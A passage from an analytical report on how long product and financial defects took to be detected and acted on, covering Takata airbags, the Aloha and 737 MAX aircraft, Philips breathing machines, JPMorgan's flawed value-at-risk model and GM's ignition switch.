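About 67 million airbags are under recall in the United States, and replacing them has taken more than a decade. At first there were too few parts, and some carmakers fitted new copies of the same inflator as a stopgap, reasoning that a new one was safer than an old one. Later the main problem was finding the owners. Old cars change hands often, and one carmaker found in 2018 that 30% of its owner details had changed within a year, according to an update from NHTSA. Persistence helped with the 2006 Ford Rangers that owners had been told not to drive,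 whose repair rate rose from 6% to 82% in ten months of 2018.

The number of cars still unrepaired is less certain. ACCESS Newswire's *Drivers Urged to Exercise Caution This Thanksgiving as Defective Airbags Still Pose* (2026), a press release from the campaigner Jerry Cox, gives a figure of more than six million, which it attributes to NHTSA. Cox has written a book about the airbags and stands to gain from publicity about them, so the figure needs confirmation.

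Inflators with a drying agent are now old enough that they might also rupture with age. In 2020 NHTSA decided not to recall most of them, as Transport Topics' *NHTSA Opts Not to Recall Takata Air Bag Inflators* reported, but it required Volkswagen to recall about 370,000 cars and promised to keep monitoring the rest. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled inflators with a drying agent after tests and simulations showed early signs of decay, according to The Business Times' *Honda, Toyota recall 1.6 million vehicles over Takata airbag rupture risk*. The carmakers found the problem before any inflators had ruptured in the recalled cars because they knew what to look for and kept examining old inflators.

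### Two other defects that came with age

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost about 18 feet of its upper fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, and the pilots landed the plane. The aircraft was 19 years old and had made 89,680 flights, most of them short hops between islands in salty air. Boeing had joined the fuselage panels of its early 737s with glue as well as rivets. Where the glue failed, moisture got in and corroded the joint, and the rivets carried loads the glue was supposed to share. Small fatigue cracks grew from neighbouring rivet holes until they linked.

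Boeing's original fuselage test also left out the effects of long-term ageing. Boeing had pressurised a fuselage section 150,000 times, far more than the Aloha aircraft's total, but had done so quickly and without years of corrosion.

Unlike Takata, Boeing recognised the underlying problem long before the accident. It changed the joint on new aircraft in 1972 and sent airlines instructions for inspecting the old ones. In 1987 the FAA required inspections of only the uppermost pair of joints, although Boeing had recommended checking others as well. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the fuselage came apart at a joint the FAA had left out. It mainly blamed Aloha's maintenance, which had missed extensive damage. Because Boeing knew of the weakness by 1972, the detection lag was close to zero, and the delay of about 16 years was in dealing with the older aircraft.

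The Dutch company Philips had a slower and less visible failure. It used polyurethane foam to reduce noise in its breathing machines, most of which were for people with sleep apnoea. The foam can break down in heat and humidity, or when owners clean the machine with ozone, and users may then inhale particles and gases. Philips recalled millions of machines in June 2021, including types it had sold since 2009. FDA inspectors later found that it had known about degrading foam in some ventilators since at least October 2015, 68 months before the recall.

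Philips could see the foam decaying by opening an old machine, but it is much harder to establish whether the foam injured anyone. Users reported headaches, breathing problems and cancer, which are also common in people who have never used the machines. From 2011 to April 2021, Philips sent the FDA only 30 reports that it linked to the foam. By the end of September 2023, the agency had received more than 116,000, including 561 that mentioned a death. Most of that increase followed the publicity about the recall, so we cannot tell from the reports when any harm began.

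## Why was the 737 MAX grounded only after a second crash?

The FAA identified the fault in the 737 MAX nine days after the first crash, then let the aircraft fly for another 18 weeks, relying on a written warning to pilots while Boeing rewrote the software. A second aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the number of people killed on board to 346.

The fullest public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote it, and it severely criticizes both Boeing and the FAA. Its explanation of how the crashes happened draws on accident investigators in Indonesia and Ethiopia and on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Whether the FAA should have acted sooner is more debatable.

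### How MCAS pushed the nose down

Boeing wanted a more efficient 737 quickly to compete with Airbus, so it put larger engines on its existing design. Because the 737 sits low, Boeing had to mount the new engines higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose was already high, extra thrust pushed it higher still, which could lead to a stall, where the wings lose lift. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also became easier to pull, although FAA rules required smooth resistance. Boeing tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that did not solve the problem, it turned to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

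It worked like this:

1. A sensor near the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had one sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight and switched sides for the next.
2. If the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to lower the nose, for up to ten seconds at a time.
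3. The pilots could stop and reverse the movement with their electric trim switches.
4. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could start again.
5. The cycle continued until the pilots used two cutout switches to disable the stabiliser's electric trim.

A sensor stuck at a high reading would therefore keep triggering MCAS. On the Lion Air flight that crashed, such a sensor triggered it more than 20 times.

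In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures. It had earlier put a more cautious version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

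Angle-of-attack sensors were known to fail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged the sensors on US aircraft. Boeing accepted the risk because it expected pilots to treat a false activation of MCAS as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for. The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds.

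An international panel of regulators found no studies to support that guidance. The NTSB found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS together with the other alerts a failed sensor sets off. These include a shaking control column, which warns of a stall, and warnings that the two pilots' airspeed or altitude displays disagree. One of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator. An alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. Most pilots did not know MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from the flight manual with the FAA's approval.

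### From first service to grounding

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2017 | Malindo Air of Malaysia flies the first passengers on a 737 MAX |
| 28 October 2018 | MCAS activates falsely on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crew lands safely |
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 on board |
| 6 November 2018 | Boeing sends airlines a bulletin about false sensor readings |
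| 7 November 2018 | The FAA issues an emergency directive |
| 10 November 2018 | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines by name |
| 3 December 2018 | The FAA completes a risk assessment, which a review board considers on 11 December |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board |
| By 12 March 2019 | Regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore ground the aircraft, as do airlines in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea, Norway, India, Turkey and elsewhere |
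| 13 March 2019 | The FAA grounds it in the United States |

The emergency directive accurately warned that a false high reading from one sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". It told crews to follow the existing runaway-stabiliser procedure and listed the warnings they might see. But it mentioned neither MCAS nor the Lion Air crash. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft, and later told Congress it did so because an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency.

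If 7 November counts as recognition, the latency was about 17 months, the detection lag was ten days from the first known false activation, and the action lag was 126 days. Almost all the delay after that activation therefore came once the FAA knew what was wrong. For Vioxx, by contrast, the detection lag was years.

Stephen Dickson, who became the FAA's administrator after the grounding, cast doubt on that date in December 2019 by telling a House hearing that the agency "really didn't know" the root cause when it assessed the risk. But he later wrote to the committee that the FAA had known after the Lion Air crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, and that by the time of the directive it had decided to require a design change. That is enough to count as recognition, even though Indonesian investigators took a year to finish their report.

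Detection was fast partly because airliner crashes are so rare that investigators examine each one. The FAA's May 2019 testimony to Congress, *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*, reported one passenger death on US airlines in more than 90 million flights over ten years. Sensor data from the crashed Lion Air plane also pointed to a cause within days, whereas a heart attack in a Vioxx patient gave no sign of its cause.

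### What the crash count could show by itself

Without the sensor data, the FAA would have had to judge the aircraft by its accident rate. Industry officials estimated from unofficial data that the 737 MAX had roughly two catastrophic accidents per million flights (ProgramBusiness, *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*). Two crashes at that rate imply about a million flights. The previous 737 model had one fatal crash per 10 million flights.

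A million flights is probably too many. The fleet grew to about 240 aircraft by the first crash and 387 by the second. If it grew steadily, the aircraft had accumulated about 290 years of service, and a million flights would mean almost ten a day for each. At five a day, the total would be about 500,000. If crashes occur independently and the 737 MAX was as safe as its predecessor, the chances are:

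| | 1 million flights | 500,000 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fatal crashes | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Chance of at least two | 0.5% | 0.1% |

By the time of the Lion Air crash, the fleet had done only about 60% of that flying, so the chance of a crash by then was between 3% and 6%. That is weak evidence against the aircraft, because manufacturers introduce many new models and one will sometimes crash early by bad luck. Two crashes are much harder to attribute to chance, even before anyone knows the cause of the second. A regulator relying only on crash counts would therefore have had good grounds to act on 10 March 2019, four months after engineers had identified the fault from a single crash.

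### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

The FAA estimated the remaining danger with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it uses to predict how many accidents a known fault will cause. The main inputs were an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a one-in-100 chance that a crew would fail to respond correctly to a false MCAS activation. The FAA also assumed that each crash would kill everyone on board and some people on the ground. It estimated that if Boeing did not fix MCAS, there would be 15.4 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the fleet's life.

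The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure puts that life at 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts it at about 45. In the same article, the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depended on the pilots:

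expected crashes = aircraft-years × false activations per aircraft-year × share of crews who fail

A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years each accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years. If one crew in 100 fails, the predicted 15.4 crashes imply 1,540 false activations, or one per 94 aircraft-years. At that rate, about three would be expected in 290 aircraft-years. Three are known to have occurred in roughly that time, on the two flights that crashed and on the Lion Air flight the day before the first crash. The FAA's estimate of how often sensors would fail seems to have been about right, but it was far too optimistic about how pilots would cope, since two of the three crews lost their aircraft.

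The estimate of 15 crashes exaggerates the danger the FAA faced that winter, however. News reports converted it to a crash every two or three years, but that is an average over the fleet's whole life, and in March 2019 the fleet was only 8% of its expected final size. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. If deliveries continued at the same pace, the fleet would accumulate about 270 aircraft-years between the assessment and the end of that month. This table gives the risk for that period, with the same rate of false activations and different assumptions about pilots:

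| Share of crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before the fix | Chance of at least one before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.29 | 25% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1.5 | 77% |

Under the FAA's assumption, the risk of continued flying was defensible but not small. At the earlier 737's accident rate and five flights a day, the same fleet would be expected to have about 0.05 fatal crashes from all causes, and MCAS would have raised that number by a little over half. If half of all crews failed, another crash before the fix was more likely than not.

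In December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews that had faced a false activation of MCAS, one of which had survived. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance of at least one crash in two false activations is 2%. That was a reason to doubt the assumption that crews could handle false activations, but it didn't prove the assumption wrong. The FAA was studying MCAS only because there had been a crash, and other crews might have dealt with false activations without reporting them. Most importantly, neither Lion Air crew had seen the FAA's directive, so the agency could hope that later crews would do better.

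At the December 2019 hearing, DeFazio said that assumption required 99 out of 100 crews to react successfully within ten seconds, amid numerous alarms (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). FlightGlobal reported that the public learned of the estimate only at that hearing, when the committee released the document.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

FAA officials considered the directive an adequate stopgap until Boeing changed the software. Ali Bahrami, then the agency's head of aviation safety, told House staff that "pilots are part of the system" and that the FAA relied on them to do certain things. He said he did not know the details of the risk assessment but believed his staff had used the process properly.

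An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said the agency had recognised an unsafe condition from the start and used the assessment to help choose a response. The representative added that such analyses often overstate the danger. This one probably understated it because it assumed so few pilot errors, though the representative may be right about such analyses in general.

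Boeing officials made a similar argument to the American Airlines pilots' union on 27 November 2018. They denied that a single failure could defeat MCAS, because they counted a trained pilot as part of the system. They said the correct procedure was the same whatever had moved the stabiliser. They also said new software might take about six weeks. In January 2019 Boeing told the FAA that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety, and proposed the lowest level of training, in which pilots would only read about MCAS.

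This view had some support. Pilots trained for a runaway stabiliser, and the crew on 28 October had landed safely without having been told about MCAS. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that no aircraft in service is free of risk. A regulator therefore has to allow some flying with known faults.

The directive told pilots which procedure to use but did not make it easier to recognise when they needed it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive's long list of possible warnings did not help pilots identify an MCAS failure. She said the warnings differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser and that the FAA should have required training. The NTSB's findings support her. On all three flights with a false activation, the crews responded differently from one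 another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the two flights that crashed, the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to start the procedure immediately.

The Ethiopian crash came four months after the directive. It showed that warning pilots was not a reliable substitute for fixing the aircraft, though one crash is not enough to estimate how often warned crews would fail. The Indonesian investigators' final report also identified reliance on one sensor as a design weakness, which no instruction to pilots could remove.

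The plan also depended on a quick fix. The six weeks Boeing had allowed ended in January 2019 and the FAA's target was July, but the aircraft was still grounded in September 2020. Closer scrutiny after the second crash and faults unrelated to MCAS caused some of the delay. Even so, an optimistic schedule made the temporary measure look safer, because the expected number of crashes rises with every month the measure has to stay in place.

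The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its overall risk-assessment processes, according to HSToday. This suggests that the process itself needed to change. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the National Academies' panel made 13 recommendations for improving it. The FAA declined to discuss its 737 MAX assessment with the panel.

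### The three days before the US grounding

On 11 March 2019, the day after the Ethiopian crash, the FAA told foreign regulators that it did not yet have the data to draw conclusions or take action. The following evening, after many of them had grounded the aircraft, the FAA's acting head said a review of the fleet's record showed "no systemic performance issues".

In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Boeing 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*, the FAA said that it had also completed a second TARAM risk analysis on 12 March, based on the most likely explanation of the Ethiopian crash. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed Bahrami that the two aircraft had followed similar flight paths. Investigators had also found a part in the wreckage showing that the flaps were retracted, a condition for MCAS to activate. Bahrami recommended grounding the 737 MAX, and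 the FAA ordered it that afternoon.

The FAA waited for evidence that the two crashes had the same cause, while other regulators grounded the plane without it. The number of crashes alone made grounding reasonable, and the FAA had a further reason to do so because it already knew of a fault that could have caused the second crash. At the rates seen until then, with one false activation per 94 aircraft-years and two in three crews failing to recover, three more days of worldwide flying carried about a 2% chance of another crash.

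## How did a new value-at-risk model hide JPMorgan's growing risk in 2012?

JPMorgan's new model, which the bank used for 15 weeks, halved the reported risk of its Chief Investment Office from $132 million to $66 million for the same positions on the same day. Over the next two months the office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, bought far more of the derivatives that were already losing money. By the end of 2012 it had lost at least $6.2 billion on them.

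Most of the public record comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by staff of both parties. The staff had emails and recorded phone calls, but four former London employees central to the events refused to be interviewed.

### What value at risk measures

To calculate VaR, a bank can take its current positions and work out what they would have gained or lost on each recent trading day. Suppose the three worst results over 40 days are losses of $12 million, $9 million and $8 million. The loss exceeds $8 million on two of the 40 days, or 5%, so the 95% VaR is $8 million.

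JPMorgan instead looked at 264 trading days and averaged the worst 33, or one-eighth, according to its lead examiner at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In the example, the worst eighth is the five days listed, which also average $8 million. When daily results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the two methods nearly always agree, because both give about 1.65 standard deviations.

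Losses can exceed VaR on the worst 5% of days, and VaR doesn't measure by how much. It also covers only a single day, while a bank may need months to sell a very large position.

### What the portfolio held

The office's Synthetic Credit Portfolio held credit derivatives, which work like insurance on companies' debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller pays out if a company defaults. Most of the portfolio followed indices that each cover many companies. By March 2012 it held at least $62 billion in an index of financially strong US companies, $71 billion in a European equivalent and $22 billion in an index of riskier US companies. These figures are the amounts of debt insured, known as notional values, and the bank could not lose all of it at once. But a small price change on positions that large can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

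JPMorgan said the portfolio was a hedge that would pay out if the economy weakened and companies defaulted. In December 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. Selling positions would have cost an estimated $400 million to $516 million. The traders instead kept most of their positions and sold insurance to offset the insurance they had bought. This made the portfolio larger and eventually turned it into a bet that companies would stay healthy.

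### From the limit breach to the disclosure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 to 19 January 2012 | The office exceeds its VaR limit of $95 million and pushes the whole bank over its limit of $125 million |
| 23 January | The bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and its chief risk officer raise the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month |
| 30 January | The bank approves the new model and applies it from 27 January |
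| 2 March | A bank analyst reports that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year |
| 23 March | The head of the office, Ina Drew, orders the traders to stop; the portfolio has roughly tripled since December, from $51 billion to $157 billion |
| 6 April | News reports reveal that JPMorgan's office is the "London Whale", whose huge trades have been moving credit markets |
| 10 May | The bank returns to the old model and discloses the losses |
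| 13 July | The bank adds $660 million to its reported losses for the first quarter |

On 10 May the bank put the loss at about $2 billion since the start of April, according to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator. The total reached $4.4 billion by the end of June.

The new model understated risk from its first day, so its latency was zero. The detection lag was at most 104 days, from 27 January to 10 May. Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the model, said he noticed the faulty results in April or May, so the action lag was between zero and about six weeks.

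### How the bank approved a model that ran on spreadsheets

Hagan had never designed a VaR model before. He worked with the traders whose risk the model would measure, and he also ran it. He told Senate staff that he never got the money for an automated database, so he spent hours each day entering data into several spreadsheets by hand.

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which had to approve such models, noticed that this process was prone to error. It asked for a plan to automate the work but set no deadline, and nobody carried out the plan. The group did little backtesting because the office lacked the data. The bank normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months, but this time the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results. They also never tested one of the model's components.

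After the bank decided to drop the model, it found a more basic mistake, according to Dear Analyst, a podcast that quotes the report of JPMorgan's internal task force. The spreadsheet miscalculated changes in hazard rates, the yearly chances of default implied by market prices. It was meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average, but it divided by "their sum instead of their average", as the British magazine New Statesman quotes the task force.

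If a hazard rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct change is the difference, 10, divided by the average, 105, which gives 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by the sum, 210, which gives 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every change. This also halved the standard deviation of the changes, which is the usual measure of volatility. If a portfolio's gains and losses are proportional to those changes, an $8 million VaR becomes $4 million.

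The task force concluded that this error had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered VaR, but it did not say how much of the fall in VaR came from the error and how much from the model's design. VaR fell by 50%, from $132 million to $66 million. Hagan said that the new model generally gave results about 20% below the old one's. If the design caused that difference, it would explain a fall to about $106 million, and the spreadsheet errors would account for the remaining $40 million. This is only a rough estimate, because his 20% may already include some of the error's effect.

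### A limit that stayed the same

The bank did not lower the office's VaR limit when it changed the model. Someone had recommended a cut from $95 million to $70 million, but even that would have been too high. The new model roughly halved the reported VaR, so the limit had to fall to about $48 million to stay as strict as before.

Because the limit stayed the same, the traders could take much more risk before reaching it. In late January a risk officer noted that VaR under the old model rose by about $1 million for every extra $1 billion in one US index. If the new model halved that increase as well, the traders could add another $58 billion before using up the $29 million between the reported VaR and the limit. In March they added $40 billion of positions that would gain if companies stayed healthy.

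On 6 April, the day the news reports appeared, the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million. The old model would have put it at $192 million, twice the limit.

### Would a backtest have caught it?

Even with a label delay of one day, a backtest would probably have missed the fault for at least seven weeks. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR on one day in 20, or once or twice in the 35 or so trading days to 16 March. The portfolio's reported losses were usually under $10 million a day in this period, so they probably never exceeded the new VaR. With a correct model, there would be about a 17% chance of no loss exceeding the VaR in 35 days, so there was no reason to reject the estimate as too low.

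The reported losses were also too low. Dealers quote a range of prices for each derivative, and the office had normally valued its positions near the middle of the range. From late January the traders used prices closer to the end that favoured them. By 16 March they had reported a loss of $161 million for the year, but a junior trader had calculated in a private spreadsheet that the loss was $593 million at middle prices. A backtest that compared VaR with the reported figures would have missed the difference.

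Several banks on the other side of the trades began disputing the Chief Investment Office's valuations in March, before JPMorgan's management acted, because the valuations determined how much collateral each side had to post. The disputes peaked at $690 million. JPMorgan's own investment bank also valued identical derivatives differently from the office.

On 10 April, the first trading day after the news reports, the office estimated a loss of $6 million for the day. Ninety minutes later, after an argument between two traders, it changed the figure to $400 million. That loss was far above either model's VaR, but some of it had probably built up over earlier weeks, so comparing it with a one-day estimate was not a fair test.

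Comparing the two models would have been much quicker. On the first day it would have shown that one of them was wrong by a factor of about two, though not which one. (A developer who replaces the test for a learned system creates the same need to run the old and new versions together.)

### The warnings that remained

The new model affected only one of the office's five kinds of risk limit, and the office broke the other four as well. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012), a letter from Senator Carl Levin that refers to events in 2013 despite its date, gives counts of the breaches. The portfolio caused six in the last quarter of 2011, 170 in the first quarter of 2012 and 160 in April alone. It exceeded one limit, on sensitivity to small changes in credit prices, for 71 trading days in a row and ended more than 1,000%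 over it. When Drew was told in February of a breach of this limit, she replied that she had "no memory" of the limit and that it was outdated.

The Comprehensive Risk Measure was a separate estimate, at 99% confidence, of how much the portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. It rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion two weeks later. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. When the analysts resumed, they got $6.3 billion for the positions held on 22 February. Peter Weiland, a senior risk manager in the office, wrote that the numbers looked "like garbage", and later said he meant they were unreliable. The bank's head of model risk defended the result because the office had added $33 billion of derivatives in seven weeks.

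The estimate was close to the eventual loss of $6.2 billion partly by coincidence, although Weiland testified that it had turned out to be accurate. It was for a severe market, but the loss came in a fairly calm one, and the traders made their largest purchases after 22 February. The estimate's tripling in seven weeks was a more useful warning and deserved an investigation even if the exact figure was wrong.

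So many other limits were broken that the old VaR model might not have stopped the traders. The Senate report says the portfolio could not have tripled without the new model, but the bank had already raised the VaR limit once and might have done so again. The VaR limit did have more force than the others, because a breach of the bank-wide limit was reported to Dimon and the rest of senior management. Bruno Iksil, the head trader, also wrote in March that the need to reduce VaR and risk-weighted assets had held back his purchases in January. Dimon's statement to Congress that the new model let the traders take more risk and "contributed to what happened" is a safer conclusion than the Senate report's.

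### What the OCC received

JPMorgan told the OCC about the limit breaches as they happened, in its routine risk reports. It also sent the OCC notices and internal emails about the new model. The bank's staff had predicted in January that the model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. The OCC did not ask about the model change or why VaR fell. Senate staff found no evidence that the OCC had reviewed the breach reports when they arrived.

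The OCC had missed earlier signs too. In the first half of 2011, the bank reported eight breaches of the Chief Investment Office's stress limits, which cap estimated losses in bad markets. Later that year, the OCC learned that the Chief Investment Office had made about $400 million but did not ask how. The gain came from a $1 billion bet on credit derivatives.

The bank also made supervision harder. It never told the OCC that the portfolio had grown from $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011, and it first mentioned the portfolio by name in a VaR report on 27 January 2012. At a meeting that month, the Chief Investment Office said it planned to shrink the portfolio. In February and March, the bank left important performance data out of its regular reports, and the OCC did not notice until after the news stories.

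JPMorgan reported the limit breaches to its regulator, the OCC, almost immediately, but the OCC learned the size of the losses much later. The breach reports alone justified a phone call to the bank. To judge how dangerous the portfolio was, the OCC would also have needed the positions and correct prices.

### Did the bank want a lower number?

JPMorgan told Senate staff that it had not changed the model to give the traders room for more risk. Its task force reported in January 2013 that the office wanted to comply with new international capital rules. The trader who ordered the model, the office's risk staff and Hagan also believed that the old one overstated risk. JPMorgan Chase's earlier presentation, *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), criticised the office's competence, describing its judgement, execution and escalation as poor.

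The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded that a key aim of the new model was to produce a lower risk figure. In December 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, sent Drew a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Changing models would provide $7 billion of that cut, though only $0.5 billion would come from the VaR model. During the January breach, the office's chief risk officer described the new model as the most important remedy, ahead of changing the positions. Martin-Artajo told Hagan to keep pressing the reviewers.

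Some evidence also supports the bank. Work on the new models began in mid-2011, months before the breach. Hagan had described his method as conservative and expected it to give higher results. When Senate staff told him about the 50% fall, he said "wow". He also noted that the bank had no losses above its VaR in the previous year. If a 95% VaR is correct and days are independent, the chance of a year without such a loss is about three in a million, so the old method probably overstated ordinary daily losses that year. But that record covered the whole bank, so it could not show that halving the estimate was right for one fast-growing portfolio.

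The Senate report accepts that the two motives can coexist, because people who believe a model exaggerates risk will expect a more accurate one to give lower results. Its case is strongest for the hurried approval in January, when the office needed to end a breach. The task force reached a similar view of that approval, finding some evidence that the reviewers had sped up under pressure and may have been more willing to overlook the model's operational flaws.

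### Model-risk rules then and since

In 2012, US banks were already subject to a rule much like the 2013 one on OCC approval. It also required someone independent of the developers to validate each model used to calculate required capital. JPMorgan did not seek approval because it meant to use the new model for internal limits and public reports. The OCC later decided that the bank should have sought approval anyway.

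The Federal Reserve and the OCC had also issued guidance in 2011 calling for "effective challenge", meaning criticism by people with the knowledge and authority to get a model changed. When the OCC examined JPMorgan after the losses, it found that the Model Review Group could not provide this. Developers had withheld documents from the group, and the bank was using 40 VaR models that the group had rejected. The OCC called the bank's management of VaR models "unsafe and unsound" and made it increase its risk-weighted assets.

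The Senate report recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. Levin went further in his letter, proposing to bar unconventional techniques until the bank had shown they were at least as accurate as the old ones. Either measure would have applied to Hagan's model in January 2012.

Even under the 2013 rule and the Federal Reserve's revised, non-binding 2026 guidance, a bank might be able to change a model it uses only for internal limits without first asking permission.

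## What did insiders know, and why did it not reach regulators?

Employees at Takata, Boeing, Merck and General Motors (GM) knew important facts about their products years before regulators acted on them. Some employees hid what they knew. More often, they did not classify it as a safety issue, or each department knew only some of the facts. Regulators also received some information and did little with it, as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) did with JPMorgan's limit breaches.

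| Fact | Known inside the company | Who knew | When officials learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata: an inflator ruptured in Switzerland | 2003 | Takata | Takata still had not told NHTSA in 2010; a news agency reported it in December 2014 |
| Takata: staff altered test reports for a customer | January 2005 | An engineer and a group vice-president | Takata gave the memo to Senate staff in December 2015 |
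| GM: a stronger ignition switch replaced a faulty one | April 2006 | The engineer who approved it, and the supplier | February 2014 |
| Boeing: a test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to MCAS | November 2012 | Engineers, test pilots and at least four employees acting for the FAA | No sign of disclosure before the crashes |
| Boeing: a sensor alert did not work | August 2017 | Boeing, its supplier and an employee acting for the FAA | After the crash of October 2018 |
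| Merck: VIGOR had three more heart attacks than its draft paper | July 2000 | Merck and at least two of the paper's authors | October 2000 |
| Merck: more patients died on Vioxx in the Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | Merck | Merck sent the FDA a milder analysis in July 2001 |
| DePuy: nearly 40% of ASR hips might fail within five years | 2011 | DePuy | The estimate became public at a trial in January 2013 |

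### How GM misclassified a deadly stall

GM's ignition-switch failure is unusually well documented. In March 2014 the company hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long to recall the cars. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected over 41 million documents. His law firm already worked for GM, which is a reason to treat his conclusions about GM's motives with care.

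In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned far more easily than GM's specification allowed. A knock or a heavy key ring could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power steering and power brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM used the switch in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

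GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the start but classed it as a "customer convenience" issue, a phrase *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* (Jalopnik) quotes from the inquiry's report. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), Valukas told a Senate subcommittee that the engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags would fail too. They therefore debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost, as would be reasonable for a defect that did not affect safety.

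The classification also kept the problem from being reported to NHTSA, because the five-day reporting period starts only once a carmaker decides that a defect affects safety.

GM had a committee that should have noticed the connection. It brought together engineers from different vehicle systems so that they could recognise when a problem in one affected another (Valukas, 2014, *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company Regarding Ignition Switch*). In practice, GM's committees made it easier for everyone to leave the problem to somebody else. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* quotes Valukas on "a troubling disavowal of responsibility made possible by a proliferation of committees".

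### The part that changed but kept its number

In April 2006 DeGiorgio approved a new version of the switch with a stronger spring and plunger, which the supplier, Delphi, began making that summer. Engineers normally give a changed part a new number. DeGiorgio kept the old one, so GM's records showed the same switch in every model year.

By 2007 other GM employees had begun looking into Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not fired. One investigator suspected the ignition and noticed that the airbag failures stopped after the 2007 model year. According to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014), DeGiorgio denied in 2009 that he had changed the switch. He later said under oath that he did not remember authorising the change.

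Each group involved with GM's switch knew something the others needed. The engineers handling complaints knew about the stalls, the crash investigators knew about the airbags, the company's lawyers knew about the lawsuits, and DeGiorgio and Delphi had both worked on the new switch. In 2011 GM's outside lawyers warned that it might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem unresolved for so long, but the investigation still made little progress.

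In 2013, an expert working for the family of Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt, solved the puzzle by taking old and new switches apart and comparing them. Valukas found that GM's investigators could have used information in the company's own databases years earlier. After the expert's discovery, GM took another ten months to begin its recalls, in February 2014. The recalls eventually covered about 2.6 million cars.

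GM first acknowledged 13 deaths and later 15, but IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries. The higher death count comes from a compensation fund, which considered more kinds of crash than GM had counted.

### When GM's ignorance became concealment

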